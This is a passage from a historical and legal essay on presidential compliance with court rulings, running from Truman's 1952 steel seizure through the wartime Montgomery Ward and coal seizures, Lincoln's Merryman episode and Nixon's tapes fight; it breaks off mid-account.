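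It is not yet clear how far the ruling reaches. Dozens of agencies have similar protections, which now appear to be on "precarious legal footing", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). On the same day, the Court upheld the protections for Federal Reserve governors in *Trump v. Cook*, according to the same report. Bomboy's *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (2026) describes the *Cook* ruling as narrow because the administration had not let the governor argue her case when Trump fired her.

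The *Slaughter* majority did not decide the question of judges on specialized courts such as the Tax Court, and it did not directly address lower-ranking officials. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that some of the majority's language was "exceptionally broad". The ruling could give Trump direct control over nearly all federal employees.

The Congressional Research Service noted that Congress could respond by abolishing these agencies or taking back their powers. It could also require a quorum or a supermajority vote before a commission may act. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who joined the majority, doubted that Congress could realistically recover the powers. Congress had granted them by simple majorities, quite possibly because it expected the agencies to be independent, and a president who now controls the agencies has a strong reason to veto a bill that takes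 the powers away. Jackson had worried that Congress would fail to use its powers in time, but here Congress had legislated, and the Court removed the agencies' independence, the condition on which Congress had granted the powers.

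## Truman's compliance and the strike that followed

The Supreme Court announced its decision at noon on Monday, 2 June 1952. When the news reached the White House, Truman signed a letter directing Sawyer to "relinquish immediately possession" of the plants, as Time reported. Sawyer gave them back that afternoon, after eight weeks of government control.

The union moved just as fast. David Feller, one of its lawyers, was in the courtroom with Arthur Goldberg. In *Thoughts about the Steel Seizure Case*, Feller (2003) recalled that Goldberg whispered "Call Phil Murray" before the justices had finished delivering their opinions. Feller found a public telephone and called him. By Feller's account, Murray at first doubted the news, then hung up and called the strike without waiting to hear whether Truman would obey the ruling. Feller was writing fifty years later without records, and he remembered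 the strike as lasting three weeks when it lasted more than seven. *Time* reported that Murray calmly finished his lunch before calling the strike.

Within hours the strike had closed most of the industry. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put the number of strikers at 560,000.

### The question of defiance

Truman complied with the Court's ruling, and he seems to have decided to do so before he knew the result. By 1 May Senator Hubert Humphrey had said that the president would accept the Court's decision, according to a reporter's question in the Truman Library (1952) transcript of that day's news conference. Three weeks later Truman refused to discuss a steel settlement "until the big Court down the street acts", according to another Truman Library transcript. An editorial in The Spokesman-Review of Spokane, Washington, reprinted in The Mossadegh Project's *Divine Rights of POTUS* (2019),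 called his remarks that day "somewhat contemptuous" of the Court but reported that he had promised to abide by the ruling.

The promise was easy for Truman to make in May because he expected to win. Milton Kayle, a lawyer on the White House staff, had warned a colleague on 1 April that the legal basis for a seizure was questionable. But in *A View from the Inside*, Kayle (2003) wrote that Truman and his senior staff still thought the Court would uphold the seizure. Kayle describes no plan for keeping the mills if they lost.

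An admirer of Truman writing fifty years later might have left such a plan out, so the order of events on 2 June is better evidence. Truman signed the letter to Sawyer before he met his advisers that evening. At the meeting, Sawyer, Lovett, Steelman, Perlman and the new Attorney General, James McGranery, discussed using the Taft-Hartley Act. The next morning a larger group, which included Truman's former aides Clark Clifford and Samuel Rosenman, also considered asking Congress for a new law. They decided against both options for the time being and arranged new talks between the union and the companies, which already had their mills back.

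Truman also did not use the excuse that Baldridge had suggested to Pine, that an injunction naming only Sawyer left the president free to hold the mills through somebody else. Maeva Marcus, whose 1977 book is the standard history of the case, explains in *Will Youngstown Survive?* (2003) that the excuse was a poor one because every brief and argument concerned the president's power, and nobody mentioned a separate power of the Secretary of Commerce. The order was therefore directed at Truman in substance, and he treated it that way.

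Truman openly disagreed with the Court. At a news conference after the ruling, a reporter asked when he could comment on it, and he said "Never," according to the American Presidency Project. In a July letter addressed to Justice Douglas, he complained of a "crazy decision" that had tied up the country. He later wrote that it was unrealistic to reserve broad powers for a declared war or an invasion, because the economy could no longer be separated from national defense. Justice Black invited Truman and the other justices to a party at his home, where Truman reportedly told Black that he didn't care for his law but the bourbon was good.

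Truman's view of the presidency had not changed either. Ken Hechler, another aide, traced it partly to Theodore Roosevelt's broad theory of the office, which Pine had rejected in April. In *Presidential Power and Truman's Seizure of the Steel Mills*, Hechler (2003) considered the seizure consistent with that theory. Truman obeyed the ruling even though he thought it was wrong about the Constitution and harmful to the war.

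### The appeal to Congress

The new talks ran from 5 to 9 June and broke down, mainly over the union shop. On the last day, Truman (1952) wrote to Senator Burnet Maybank asking the Senate not to act on the dispute, since even stating its views might upset the bargaining. The next day he asked a joint session of Congress to act quickly.

In the speech (Truman Library, 1952), Truman said there were two main ways to reopen the mills, government operation or an injunction of the Taft-Hartley kind. He said Congress could choose either, but the Court had left him only the second. He quoted Justices Black, Frankfurter and Jackson to show that Congress had the power to authorize a seizure.

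Truman wanted a law that would let him hold the mills until the two sides settled. Special boards would work out what the owners should receive for the use of their property and what the workers should earn, so that a seizure would not freeze wages as the Court had in May. Truman expected both sides to be keener to settle because the owners might get less than their normal profits and the workers less than they thought they deserved. He asked Congress, if it insisted on an injunction, to pass a law directing him to seek one immediately, without a board of inquiry.

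Truman repeated his objections to the Taft-Hartley Act and added two more. A judge might refuse an injunction because the union had already waited 99 days, and an injunction had failed to get the coal mines working again in 1950.

Shortly after Truman's message to Congress, the Senate voted 47 to 32 against a proposal along the lines he had suggested. It also rejected two other seizure proposals, then voted 49 to 30 to ask him to use the Taft-Hartley Act.

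Truman refused. Time reported that he told a press conference that the House and Senate could not tell him what to do, whatever they thought. His refusal was consistent with his having obeyed the Court within hours, because the Court had issued a binding judgment, whereas the Senate had only asked him to use a power that the 1947 act left to his discretion. He had asked Congress to make the choice by passing a law, and it did not pass one before the strike ended.

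Truman's case against Taft-Hartley looks weaker in hindsight. He complained that a board of inquiry could take a week or ten days to report. But a board appointed on 10 June could have finished by 20 June, and an 80-day injunction would then have lasted into September, past the strike's actual end on 24 July. His doubt that an injunction would restore production was more reasonable. An injunction needed the steelworkers' cooperation as much as the seizure had, and Murray had said the union would resist one and strike again as soon as it expired.

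### Section 18 and the settlement

On 12 June the government began ordering steel directly from the mills to prepare for a seizure under Section 18 of the Selective Service Act, as Clark had recommended in his opinion. Even so, Truman is supposed to have called Clark "my biggest mistake". An article from the Supreme Court Historical Society (2013) attributes the remark to resentment over Clark's vote in the steel case.

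The union meanwhile tried to split the companies. It settled with Lukens Steel on 11 June and with Pittsburgh Steel on 27 June. Bethlehem reached a tentative agreement on 23 June, but the other producers forced it to withdraw. On 3 July the companies still holding out pledged not to accept a union shop, which they now presented as the main issue in the strike.

On 15 July Roger Putnam, the economic stabilization administrator, offered the steel companies a price increase of $5.60 a ton if the strike ended quickly. Four days later the New York Times reported that Truman would probably seize the mills under Section 18 within a week. The plan reportedly included drafting the steelworkers and ordering them to work in the mills, so it threatened the union as well as the companies.

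On the morning of 24 July Truman called Fairless and Murray to the Oval Office, gave them secret figures on the damage to the war effort, and told them to settle. He warned Fairless that otherwise he would "have to do some things you won't like". They reached an agreement by 4:45 that afternoon, and the union ordered its members back to work.

The terms were close to what the Wage Stabilization Board had recommended in March. The steelworkers got a raise of 16 cents an hour and another 6 cents in benefits. The Board had proposed a raise starting at 12.5 cents and reaching 17.5 cents in January 1953. They got time and one-eighth for Sunday work instead of the Board's time and a quarter. New employees had to join the union but could withdraw between their 15th and 30th days. Feller called this a charade that let the companies say they had not accepted a "compulsory" union shop. Workers rarely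 withdrew, and the two sides dropped the provision in 1956.

In April the companies had rejected a secret offer of a $4.50 a ton price increase and held out for at least $5.50. In July they got $5.60. An extra dollar in April might still not have prevented the strike, since the two sides disagreed over the union shop for much of June and July. Truman had refused to go higher partly because he feared that one exception would lead to others, but he eventually made the exception, and the strike took place anyway.

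### What the strike cost

The strike lasted 53 days and cut steel output by more than 19 million tons, about 90 percent of two months' production. One estimate put the total loss of output at $4 billion. The Federal Reserve estimated that industrial production fell to its 1949 level. By mid-July, companies that had run short of steel had laid off half a million workers, and 1.5 million people lost work before the mills were back at full production. The mills needed about three weeks to clean and relight their furnaces. Railroads loaded fewer cars in one early July week than in any week since records began, and California growers faced a $200 million loss because of a shortage of tin for cans.

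Both sides had promised on 9 June to help produce the steel that the forces in Korea needed, and on 19 June some steelworkers agreed to go back to finish critical orders, but defense production still suffered. By 17 June the factories making trucks, bazooka rockets, mortar shells and two kinds of tank had closed or cut their shifts. Most steel stocks, including those held for defense, had run out by early July. On 22 July the Army shut its largest shell-making plant. Nearly four-fifths of small defense contractors had to close.

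Truman was right that a strike would do great damage, but the damage came more slowly than he had suggested. In April his advisers had told him that even a ten-day strike would endanger the war effort, and the U.S. Supreme Court summarized his belief that a stoppage would "immediately jeopardize our national defense". Serious shortages in weapons plants appeared after about two weeks, and the worst came in the last three weeks of the strike. Fowler's sworn forecast, in which the damage built up over eight weeks, was much more accurate. The strike's effect on the fighting in Korea is harder to judge, because the evidence includes secret figures that Truman used to press two men to settle.

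Truman never tried the Taft-Hartley Act, so the strike does not show that seizure was the only way to keep the mills open. As Pine had pointed out in April, the Act would have had to fail as well.

### What defiance would have required

If Truman had refused to sign the letter on 2 June, he would have achieved very little, because the government had almost no presence in the mills. Feller wrote that, apart from the flag, the seizure had changed "absolutely nothing" about how they ran. Sawyer had a small organization in Washington and a list of company presidents who had agreed to act as operating managers. Truman's order therefore took effect only if other people chose to carry it out.

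The steelworkers were the most likely to help Truman defy the Court. They preferred seizure to an injunction and had walked out in April only when Pine ended the seizure. If Truman had been willing to ignore the Court's ruling, he could also have ignored its wage freeze and offered them the raise they wanted. Murray had already sent them back to work once at Truman's request.

Murray had strong reason to hesitate, because Pine's injunction covered anyone who knew of it and acted in concert with Sawyer. Feller recalled that Murray did not want to repeat the experience of John L. Lewis, the miners' leader, whose union had paid heavy fines for contempt. But a judge would have found it hard to punish half a million men for going to their usual jobs, and Murray might have taken the risk for a good contract.

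The company presidents had far less reason to cooperate, since the largest companies were the plaintiffs. In April they had run the mills for Sawyer under protest because a judge would soon decide who was right. Now the Supreme Court had ruled for them, and they no longer had to worry about criminal penalties for resisting. If a company president had taken down the flag and stopped sending reports to the Commerce Department, Truman would have had no lawful way to stop him.

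Some of the companies might have preferred the seizure to a strike. Howard Holtzman, a lawyer for the Colorado Fuel and Iron Company, told Feller in April that his company had stayed out of the lawsuit because it did not want to tell its board that it had won a great legal victory but the men were on strike. The other companies had also done well in May, selling steel while the Court's freeze kept wages at the 1950 level. But if Truman had defied the Court to keep the steelworkers on the job, he would have had to give them a raise, and the companies would have had to pay for it.

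Truman would then have had to replace the company presidents. He could have sent soldiers to guard the gates, as Roosevelt did at Inglewood in 1941, but Roosevelt nearly had the owners' consent. Truman would have needed people to run about 70 companies, and a Youngstown vice president had sworn that steelmaking needed constant attention from experienced staff. The engineers and foremen with that experience worked for the companies and could expect to keep working for them after Truman left office in January 1953.

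To keep the mills in defiance of the ruling, Truman would also have needed money. Under his April order, the companies' managers collected and spent it in the companies' names. Without those managers, the government would have had to meet the payroll itself, although the Senate had considered forbidding it to spend public money on running the mills. Banks and steel buyers would have had to deal with officials who, according to the Supreme Court, had no right to the plants.

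Finally, defying the ruling would have required someone to sign the orders. Sawyer had been slow to raise wages even when the courts allowed it, and after 2 June he would have risked jail for contempt. Truman could have dismissed him, but a replacement would have faced the same risk. Members of Congress had already called for Truman's impeachment in April, when he could still say that the courts had not ruled.

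Truman could probably have had the workers' cooperation, so that was not what held him back. He could not have kept the managers, and he had little chance of replacing them before the furnaces went cold. There is no evidence that he worked this out on 2 June, and he had promised to obey the ruling before he knew he would lose. But if he had broken the promise, the steelworkers would probably have been working for companies that neither recognized the seizure nor paid the raise, and they would have gone on strike anyway.

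## Seizures that met refusal: Montgomery Ward in 1944 and the coal mines in 1946

In 1952 the steel presidents protested in reply to Sawyer's telegram but ran their mills for him, so the government never had to manage the mills without them. The government got less cooperation in two earlier seizures. In 1944 the chairman of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and retail company, refused to take its orders, and in 1946 the coal miners refused to work under its contract.

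### Carrying out the chairman

Montgomery Ward had more than 600 stores, about 70,000 employees and 30 million customers, many of them farmers. Its chairman, Sewell Avery, detested unions and Roosevelt's New Deal, and he refused to follow the National War Labor Board's decisions. Roosevelt had set up the Board in January 1942, after employers and unions agreed to give up strikes and lockouts during the war. The Board decided labor disputes but could not enforce its decisions, which a federal appeals court called "at most, advisory". Nearly everyone accepted them anyway. According to the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co* (1945), the Board and its branches handled about 362,000 cases up to October 1944 and sent only 31 to the president.

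In 1942 the Board ordered Avery to accept maintenance of membership, which requires union members to stay in the union until the contract ends. He refused until Roosevelt personally told him to comply, and then signed a one-year contract under protest. When it ran out, he would not extend it, saying the union no longer represented most of the workers. The union struck in Chicago on 12 April 1944, and 5,500 people stopped work. Time reported that truck drivers from another union refused to make deliveries and that the Post Office withdrew 30 mail clerks who had nothing to do.

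Roosevelt ordered the Secretary of Commerce, Jesse Jones, to seize the Chicago properties on 25 April. *Remembering the Montgomery Ward Seizure* (Waxman and Weitzman, 2020) reports that Secretary of War Henry Stimson had pleaded with Roosevelt not to send soldiers to "sell women's panties over the counter of a store". Soldiers still went in on 26 April, with a US marshal and eight deputies. The next morning Attorney General Francis Biddle confronted Avery in his office. Avery would not leave his chair, so Biddle had soldiers carry him out of the building. "You New Dealer!" Avery snarled at him. Newspapers across the country ran the photograph of Avery being carried out on their front pages.

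Removing Avery from the building changed little about how the company ran. Time reported that bundles still poured out to the trucks and that all but the top executives still supervised work from their offices. Federal agents patrolled the plant and handcuffed and jailed a junior executive who tore down a poster forbidding dismissals without government approval. Avery still managed most of the company's affairs by telephone. The Commerce Department only "nominally ran" the company, according to the American Heritage Center's *Defiance and Consequences* (2018), and could not have done much more while the managers took instructions from Avery.

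The union won a new election, and Jones returned the properties on 9 May, less than two weeks after the soldiers arrived. By then a Gallup poll had found that about 60 percent of Americans thought the seizure was a mistake.

### The Army takes over the stores

Avery still refused to accept the Board's terms, and in December a strike broke out at his Detroit stores. Roosevelt condemned "strikes by employers against their Government" in a statement available from the American Presidency Project. This time he assigned the seizure to the Army. According to Fairchild and Grossman (1959) in *The Army and Industrial Manpower*, the Army's official history of its labor policy, the War Department objected strongly because it did not want to run a mail-order business and feared for its prestige. It was given the job because the Commerce Department had failed.

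On 28 December Major General Joseph Byron took over stores, warehouses and offices in seven cities. Time's *The Army's Here Again* describes how Byron left Avery at his desk and moved into the office next door. Company officials refused to hand over the books, so his officers searched for them and found them. Avery told reporters, "I am still running this place," but by the end of the week he had no work to do.

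Avery and other executives declined to run the business under Byron's direction, according to *U.S. Takes Over More Properties Of Ward Firm* (The Bend Bulletin, 1945). Byron sent his own people, including officers with long experience in retailing, to each seized property to replace anyone who refused instructions. He took steps to have the draft authorities reclassify those replaced, and he asked the Justice Department to bring in the FBI. On 2 January he seized two more Detroit warehouses because his officers could not operate effectively without them. The Army eventually dismissed store managers and senior supervisors.

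Byron could run the occupation with a small staff, which Time reported as 75 officers, 50 enlisted men and women, and 15 civilians when the seizure ended. This was possible partly because the clerks and warehouse workers stayed, and many of them wanted the Army there. In Detroit, the strikers ended a 19-day picket line and marched off waving American flags. The Army also ran only ten of the company's 640 stores, along with some of its mail-order operations. Byron let company officials continue managing the rest from the Chicago headquarters.

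The Army found it harder to make the company change its labor policy. The Army's lawyers feared that enforcing the union's main demands would harm the government's case in court, so for months the Army did little about maintenance of membership. The Board had also ordered about $800,000 in back pay. The Army hoped to pay this from the stores' earnings, which were never enough. By its own count, the Army paid out $1.2 million more than it took in. Ward's gave it a check for $719,320 and kept the rest as compensation for damage to the business.

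After the Army left in October 1945, Avery at once cancelled maintenance of membership and the deduction of union dues from pay, but he let the workers keep the raises the Army had given them. A War Department official said, "We haven't accomplished a damned thing," which was too harsh given the raises. Fairchild and Grossman judge more fairly that seizure worked as a means of enforcement while it lasted.

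### Whether a store produces anything

The government had a seizure statute for Montgomery Ward but none for steel, though lawyers disagreed about whether the statute applied to Ward's. The War Labor Disputes Act of 1943 let the president seize any facility "equipped for the manufacture, production, or mining" of articles that the war effort might require. Ward's owned three factories, but they made less than 2 percent of what it sold, and Roosevelt's December order did not cover the factories.

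The government sued on the day Byron moved in, asking a judge to declare the seizure lawful. Judge Philip Sullivan of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois ruled against the government on 27 January 1945 in *United States v. Montgomery Ward & Co*. He had consulted several dictionaries and found none that defined "production" to include "distribution". He also rejected the claim that the president could seize the stores as commander in chief. Sullivan wrote that a president might take property the armed forces urgently needed, but could not take a retailer far from any fighting on the grounds that a labor dispute might someday interrupt useful supplies.

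Sullivan suspended his own judgment during the appeal, so the Army stayed. In June a divided appeals court reversed him, holding that production included handling and transporting goods. The government gave the properties back at 11:59 p.m. on 18 October, the day before it was due to file its answer in the Supreme Court. On 5 November the justices set aside the appeals court's ruling and had the case dismissed as moot, meaning there was nothing left to decide.

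Sullivan had the stronger reading of the act's wording. Congress had listed three ways of making or extracting things, and selling overalls from a catalogue is not obviously one of them. The government's best reply was that Ward's had claimed to be essential to the war in 35,466 applications for priority access to scarce goods. This shows that the stores were useful, but the act also required a facility to be equipped to produce something. Waxman and Weitzman nevertheless think the government would probably have won in the Supreme Court.

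The case left no precedent, but the government's lawyers reused its arguments in 1952. Biddle had advised Roosevelt that he could seize Ward's under the statute or the Constitution alone. Waxman and Weitzman found that Truman's lawyers copied most of the constitutional part of the Ward briefs almost word for word for Judge Pine. Fred Vinson, who had advised Biddle on the seizures as a wartime official, quoted Biddle's opinion in his steel dissent.

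### The coal strike of November 1946

Truman seized most of the country's soft-coal mines in May 1946, under the same 1943 act. Secretary of the Interior Julius Krug then signed a contract with John L. Lewis, president of the United Mine Workers, that gave the miners higher wages, a safety code, and welfare and medical funds. The mine owners had opposed many of these terms and were not parties to the contract. Their managers stayed on with the title of operating manager, which Sawyer also used in 1952, and the government could remove them.

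In October Lewis asked to renegotiate under a clause in an earlier contract that let either side reopen the terms. Krug answered that the new contract lasted as long as the government held the mines. On 15 November Lewis gave notice that the contract would end at midnight on 20 November and sent copies to the miners for their "official information". The miners had a tradition of "no contract, no work", so he did not need to mention a strike.

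The government went to court on 18 November. Judge T. Alan Goldsborough immediately issued a temporary order, without hearing the union, against keeping the notice in effect or encouraging a walkout. Miners began leaving that day, and by midnight on 20 November the strike was in full force, idling mines that supplied most of the nation's soft coal. Lewis had recently described the miners as "400,000 men who now serve the Government of the United States".

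Goldsborough tried Lewis and the union for contempt and found both guilty on 3 December. Lewis told him in court that he and the union would not change their policy. The next day the judge fined Lewis $10,000 and the union $3.5 million. The government had not asked him to jail Lewis, because its lawyer, John Sonnett, said a jail sentence then "can accomplish nothing", the N.Z. Press Association's *Heavily Fined* reported. Sonnett may have thought that Lewis could not call off the strike as easily from a cell, and that the miners would resent his imprisonment.

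Lewis ended the strike on 7 December, three days after the fines, and told the miners to work under the existing terms until 31 March. He said he wanted the Supreme Court to consider the case without the pressure of an economic crisis. The timing suggests that the fines mattered more than he admitted. The union did not have to pay them during its appeal, but Goldsborough could have imposed more if the strike had gone on. Coal shortages were also spreading to other industries, and the public was turning against the union. But the miners went back because Lewis told them to, just as they had walked out on his notice. The government could use fines to put pressure on Lewis and the union, but it had no comparable way to pressure 400,000 miners.

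### The fines in the Supreme Court

The union's main defense was the Norris-LaGuardia Act of 1932, which barred federal courts from issuing most injunctions in labor disputes. In *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), the Supreme Court held that the act did not apply when the government was the employer. Vinson, writing for the Court, reasoned that the government had taken the owners' place in bargaining with the miners when it seized the mines, and that Lewis had accepted this by signing a contract with Krug.

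Felix Frankfurter disagreed. He thought the government was "running" the mines only in a loose sense, and that the miners were not its employees in the way Interior Department staff were. Robert Jackson also thought the 1932 act barred the injunction.

Both still voted to uphold the criminal contempt, on Vinson's second ground. Goldsborough could keep things as they were while he decided whether the act applied, and anyone under a court's order had to obey it until a court set it aside. Lewis and the union had "determined for themselves the validity of the order", Vinson wrote, so the judge could punish them even if they turned out to be right about the law. The rule did not protect a court whose claim to authority was frivolous, but the question here was serious.

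The Court upheld Lewis's fine but decided that the union's was too large to impose unconditionally. It cut the punishment for past disobedience to $700,000. The other $2.8 million was meant to make the union obey in future, and the union would owe it only if it failed to comply within five days of the Court's formal order. To comply, the union had to withdraw the November notice and tell its members it had done so.

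### Comparison with steel

The cases differ from the steel seizure in who refused and in what the government did about it.

| Seizure | Legal basis | Who refused | Force used | Did production continue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montgomery Ward, April 1944 | 1943 act and a claim of constitutional power; no ruling | Avery | Soldiers carried him out | Yes, with his managers still in place |
| Montgomery Ward, December 1944 | Same claims; courts split | Avery and senior managers | Army officers replaced managers, with threats of the draft | Yes, in the seized properties |
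| Coal, 1946 | 1943 act | The miners, led by Lewis | Injunction and fines | No, for more than two weeks |
| Steel, 1952 | No statute; the Supreme Court ruled it illegal | Companies sued but kept working; steelworkers left when the seizure lapsed | None | Yes, until the courts ended the seizure |

A stronger legal basis did not mean more production. The coal mines stopped even though the government's authority was clearest there, while the steel mills ran for three weeks without interruption under its weakest authority. The law mattered more once somebody had refused to cooperate. In 1946 the government could ask a judge to fine the people who were holding up production, because the judge accepted its right to run the mines. Truman lost that kind of court support in 1952, when the judges ruled against him.

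The two Ward seizures and the coal strike suggest that the government could more easily replace a few managers by force than hundreds of thousands of miners. Fairchild and Grossman describe another company that the government kept running without its owners. The S. A. Woods Company of Boston, a shell maker whose president and vice president held a controlling interest, refused the Board's terms in August 1942. After about a month the War Department decided to bring in the Murray Company of Texas, a maker of cotton-processing machinery, which ran the plant for the rest of the war.

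Even there the War Department had only one firm's managers to replace, and it never used the method again. Its earlier attempt at Air Associates, an aircraft-parts maker it seized in 1941, had gone worse. The department got the board of directors to install new managers, but production fell behind within three months after the government left and improved only when the old managers returned. Replacing the managers of the whole steel industry would have been harder.

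Workers sometimes returned when the Army arrived. In November 1943 a small union at leather tanneries around Salem, Massachusetts, ignored a personal appeal from Roosevelt to end its strike. The War Department took over the tanneries on 24 November, and when they reopened two days later, 82 percent of the workforce reported. Soldiers had also broken the strike at the Inglewood aircraft plant in 1941. These were local disputes, and the people who went back already knew the work. In coal the government would have faced a national union whose members followed their leader, and it did not test whether soldiers could bring them back.

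Late in the war, the government tried to keep workers in war industries by threatening to draft men who left essential jobs, but Fairchild and Grossman conclude that the program "seems to have accomplished very little". A journalist they cite estimated that in January and February 1945, controls and threats drew 400,000 workers into the most urgent jobs, while 300,000 others left such jobs to look for peacetime work. That record gave little reason to expect that Truman's reported plan to draft the steelworkers in 1952 would work.

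## Lincoln and Nixon before court orders they rejected

Abraham Lincoln in 1861 and Richard Nixon in 1974 both faced court rulings that a few loyal people could have kept from taking effect. Holding one prisoner in a fort or destroying a box of tapes takes far fewer people than running the coal mines or the steel mills. Lincoln's officers refused to obey the ruling, and he defended what they had done. Nixon obeyed, and the evidence he handed over led to his resignation.

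### The prisoner at Fort McHenry

In April 1861, days after the Civil War began, a mob in Baltimore attacked Massachusetts soldiers on their way to defend Washington. Railroad bridges north of the city were then burned, and for several days the capital was nearly cut off. Congress was not due to meet until July. On 27 April Lincoln authorized General Winfield Scott, the Army's commander, to suspend prisoners' right to habeas corpus wherever he met resistance near the military route from Philadelphia to Washington. Vladeck notes in *Lincoln, Taney, and Ex parte Merryman* that Lincoln did not make the order public for months.

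At about two in the morning on 25 May, soldiers arrested John Merryman, a Maryland landowner and militia officer, on suspicion of helping to destroy the bridges, and locked him up in Fort McHenry in Baltimore. His lawyers went to Chief Justice Roger Taney at his home in Washington. Taney ordered General George Cadwalader, the fort's commander, to bring Merryman to a Baltimore courtroom at 11 a.m. on 27 May and explain why he was holding him.

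The printed report of *Ex parte Merryman* (Circuit Court, D. Maryland, 1861) describes what followed. Cadwalader stayed away and sent a colonel with a letter, in which he wrote that the president had authorized him to suspend the writ and asked Taney to wait until he had instructions from Lincoln. The colonel had not brought Merryman, and Taney ordered the US marshal to bring Cadwalader in for contempt. The next morning the marshal sent in his name at the fort's outer gate, and a messenger told him there was no answer. Taney said the marshal had the power to raise a posse but excused him from trying, because the opposing force was "so notoriously superior".

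After the hearing, Army headquarters sent Cadwalader his instructions in a letter of 28 May. Citing Lincoln's authority, it told him to keep politely declining to produce prisoners and to promise an answer when the troubles were over.

Taney held that only Congress can suspend habeas corpus. The clause that allows suspension is in Article I, which deals with Congress. When Thomas Jefferson thought Aaron Burr's conspiracy justified a suspension, he put the matter to Congress and claimed no power to do it himself. Even the English crown needed an act of Parliament to suspend it. Taney also held that the Army could not keep a civilian from the courts, which were open in Baltimore and had met no resistance except from the Army. He concluded that Merryman was entitled to go free at once, but wrote that "a force too strong for me to overcome" had resisted his authority. He had the clerk send the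 papers to Lincoln, leaving the president to decide how to make people respect the courts.

### Lincoln's defense and the 1863 act

Lincoln neither released Merryman nor appealed. He answered in his *July 4th Message to Congress* (1861), asking whether "all the laws but one" should go unexecuted, and the government fall to pieces, to avoid breaking that one. He went on to deny that he had broken any law, though people often remember the passage as a claim that a president may do so in an emergency. The Constitution allows suspension of habeas corpus during a rebellion but does not specify who may order it. Lincoln did not believe the framers meant the danger to run its course until Congress could meet, since the rebels might prevent it from meeting at all.

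Taney had the better textual argument, because the clauses around the one on habeas corpus all concern legislation. Lincoln's argument was strongest in April, when Congress was away and the railroads were cut. It was much weaker by the time he made it, because Congress was in session and could decide for itself. That August Congress passed a law approving his emergency measures, but lawyers still disagree about whether the law covered habeas corpus.

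In *An Act relating to Habeas Corpus* of 3 March 1863, Congress authorized the president to suspend the writ anywhere in the country while the rebellion lasted. If an officer certified under oath that he held a prisoner on the president's authority, the judge had to halt the habeas proceedings. The Secretaries of State and War had to give judges lists of the civilians they were holding from states where the federal courts still operated. If a grand jury finished its session without indicting a prisoner on the list, the judge had to order his discharge once he took an oath of allegiance. An officer who refused to release him faced at least six months in jail. Congress did not say whether Lincoln had needed its permission in 1861, but he relied on the statute when he suspended the writ nationwide in September 1863 in *Proclamation 104*.

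In July 1861 the Army handed Merryman to the civil authorities. A grand jury indicted him for treason, and he went home on bail. The government never tried him. He later named a son Roger Brooke Taney Merryman.

### Whether Lincoln defied anyone

In *Lincoln and Habeas* (2009), law professor John Yoo called Lincoln's response "outright presidential defiance" and wrote that Taney had ordered Merryman's release. Seth Barrett Tillman, another law professor, disputes both points. He argues in *Merryman Redux* (2019) that Cadwalader was the only defendant, and that a court order does not bind someone who was not a party and had no chance to be heard. Lincoln first received a report of the case on 30 May, by which time the hearing had ended and it was too late to produce Merryman there. In his final order, Taney told a clerk to send Lincoln some papers but did not tell anyone to release Merryman.

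Michael Stokes Paulsen, a constitutional scholar, uses *Ex parte Merryman* to argue that presidents have a "Merryman Power" to refuse court orders they believe to be unconstitutional, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog. If Lincoln defied no order, the case is not a precedent for that power. Emerging Civil War's *Ex parte Merryman Revisited* (2026) agrees with Tillman and blames the popular story on Taney's embellishments.

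The printed report confirms Tillman's account of the final order. He concedes that Cadwalader disobeyed the order to produce Merryman, but thinks the general had some excuse because he had less than a day to find a lawyer. Tillman's argument about the parties proves less than it seems to, because Truman treated the 1952 injunction as binding on himself even though it named Sawyer, not Truman. Richard Fallon, whom Tillman quotes, wrote that Lincoln "oversaw and defended" his officers' defiance, and this fits the evidence better than either Yoo's version or Tillman's.

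Tillman's argument is much harder to make about an incident in Washington that October, recorded in *United States ex rel. Murphy v. Porter* (Circuit Court, District of Columbia, 1861). A father wanted the Army to discharge his son, who he said had enlisted while under 18. Judge William Merrick issued a writ to General Andrew Porter, who was in charge of military policing in the city. Porter arrested the lawyer who delivered it, and an armed guard appeared outside Merrick's house. Merrick's two colleagues ordered Porter to explain why they should not hold him in contempt, but the deputy marshal did not deliver the order and swore that the president had told him not to.

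Lincoln was not a party to that case either, but he had personally stopped an officer from delivering the court's order. The judges wrote that their dispute was now with the president and that they had "no physical power" to enforce the law against his soldiers. They took no further steps. Courts also depend on other people's cooperation, and the officer obeyed the president.

Lincoln could also count on his officers partly because the men most likely to refuse his orders had already left. He told Congress in July that large numbers of Army and Navy officers had resigned, many of them to fight for the South.

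### The dismissal of Archibald Cox

When Nixon tried to keep his tapes, he lacked the kind of support Lincoln had. In June 1972 burglars working for his reelection campaign broke into the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington, and White House aides helped cover up who was behind it. Archibald Cox, a special prosecutor in the Justice Department, demanded nine of the recordings that Nixon had secretly made of his own conversations. A federal appeals court upheld the demand in October 1973. Instead of handing over the tapes, Nixon offered to have Senator John Stennis check them, but Cox refused.

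On 20 October Nixon told the Attorney General, Elliot Richardson, to fire Cox. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy, William Ruckelshaus, also refused and lost his job. That left Robert Bork, the Solicitor General, as acting head of the department, and Bork fired Cox the same evening.

As the government's lawyer had warned in the steel case, a president can replace an official who will not act. A refusal stops an order only if every possible replacement also refuses. If one person can do the job with a letter, the president needs only one willing replacement.

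But the dismissals "backfired spectacularly", in the words of the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press. News broadcasts showed FBI agents sealing Cox's offices. Three days later Nixon's lawyer, Charles Alan Wright, appeared before Judge John Sirica, and everyone expected Wright to present the Stennis plan. According to Time's *Seven Tumultuous Days* (1973), Wright had reviewed a change of course with Nixon 45 minutes before the hearing. "This President does not defy the law," Wright told Sirica, and promised full compliance. On 1 November Bork appointed a new special prosecutor, Leon Jaworski, who later subpoenaed recordings of 64 more conversations.

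Firing the man who was investigating the president would have caused an uproar anyway, so it is hard to say how much the two resignations contributed. They probably made it worse, because two senior law officers in Nixon's administration had given up their jobs rather than fire him.

The White House only partly kept Wright's promise. It said two of the nine tapes did not exist, and a third had 18½ minutes of buzzing where someone had erased a conversation.

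### The eight hours

In 1973 a White House press officer said that Nixon would follow a "definitive" ruling by the Supreme Court. But when Nixon took his objection to Jaworski's subpoena to the Court, he would not promise to obey. At the hearing in July 1974, his lawyer, James St. Clair, told the justices that the president was not above the law but avoided saying what Nixon would do if he lost. St. Clair told reporters afterwards that he did not know, and Jaworski said he was "appalled".

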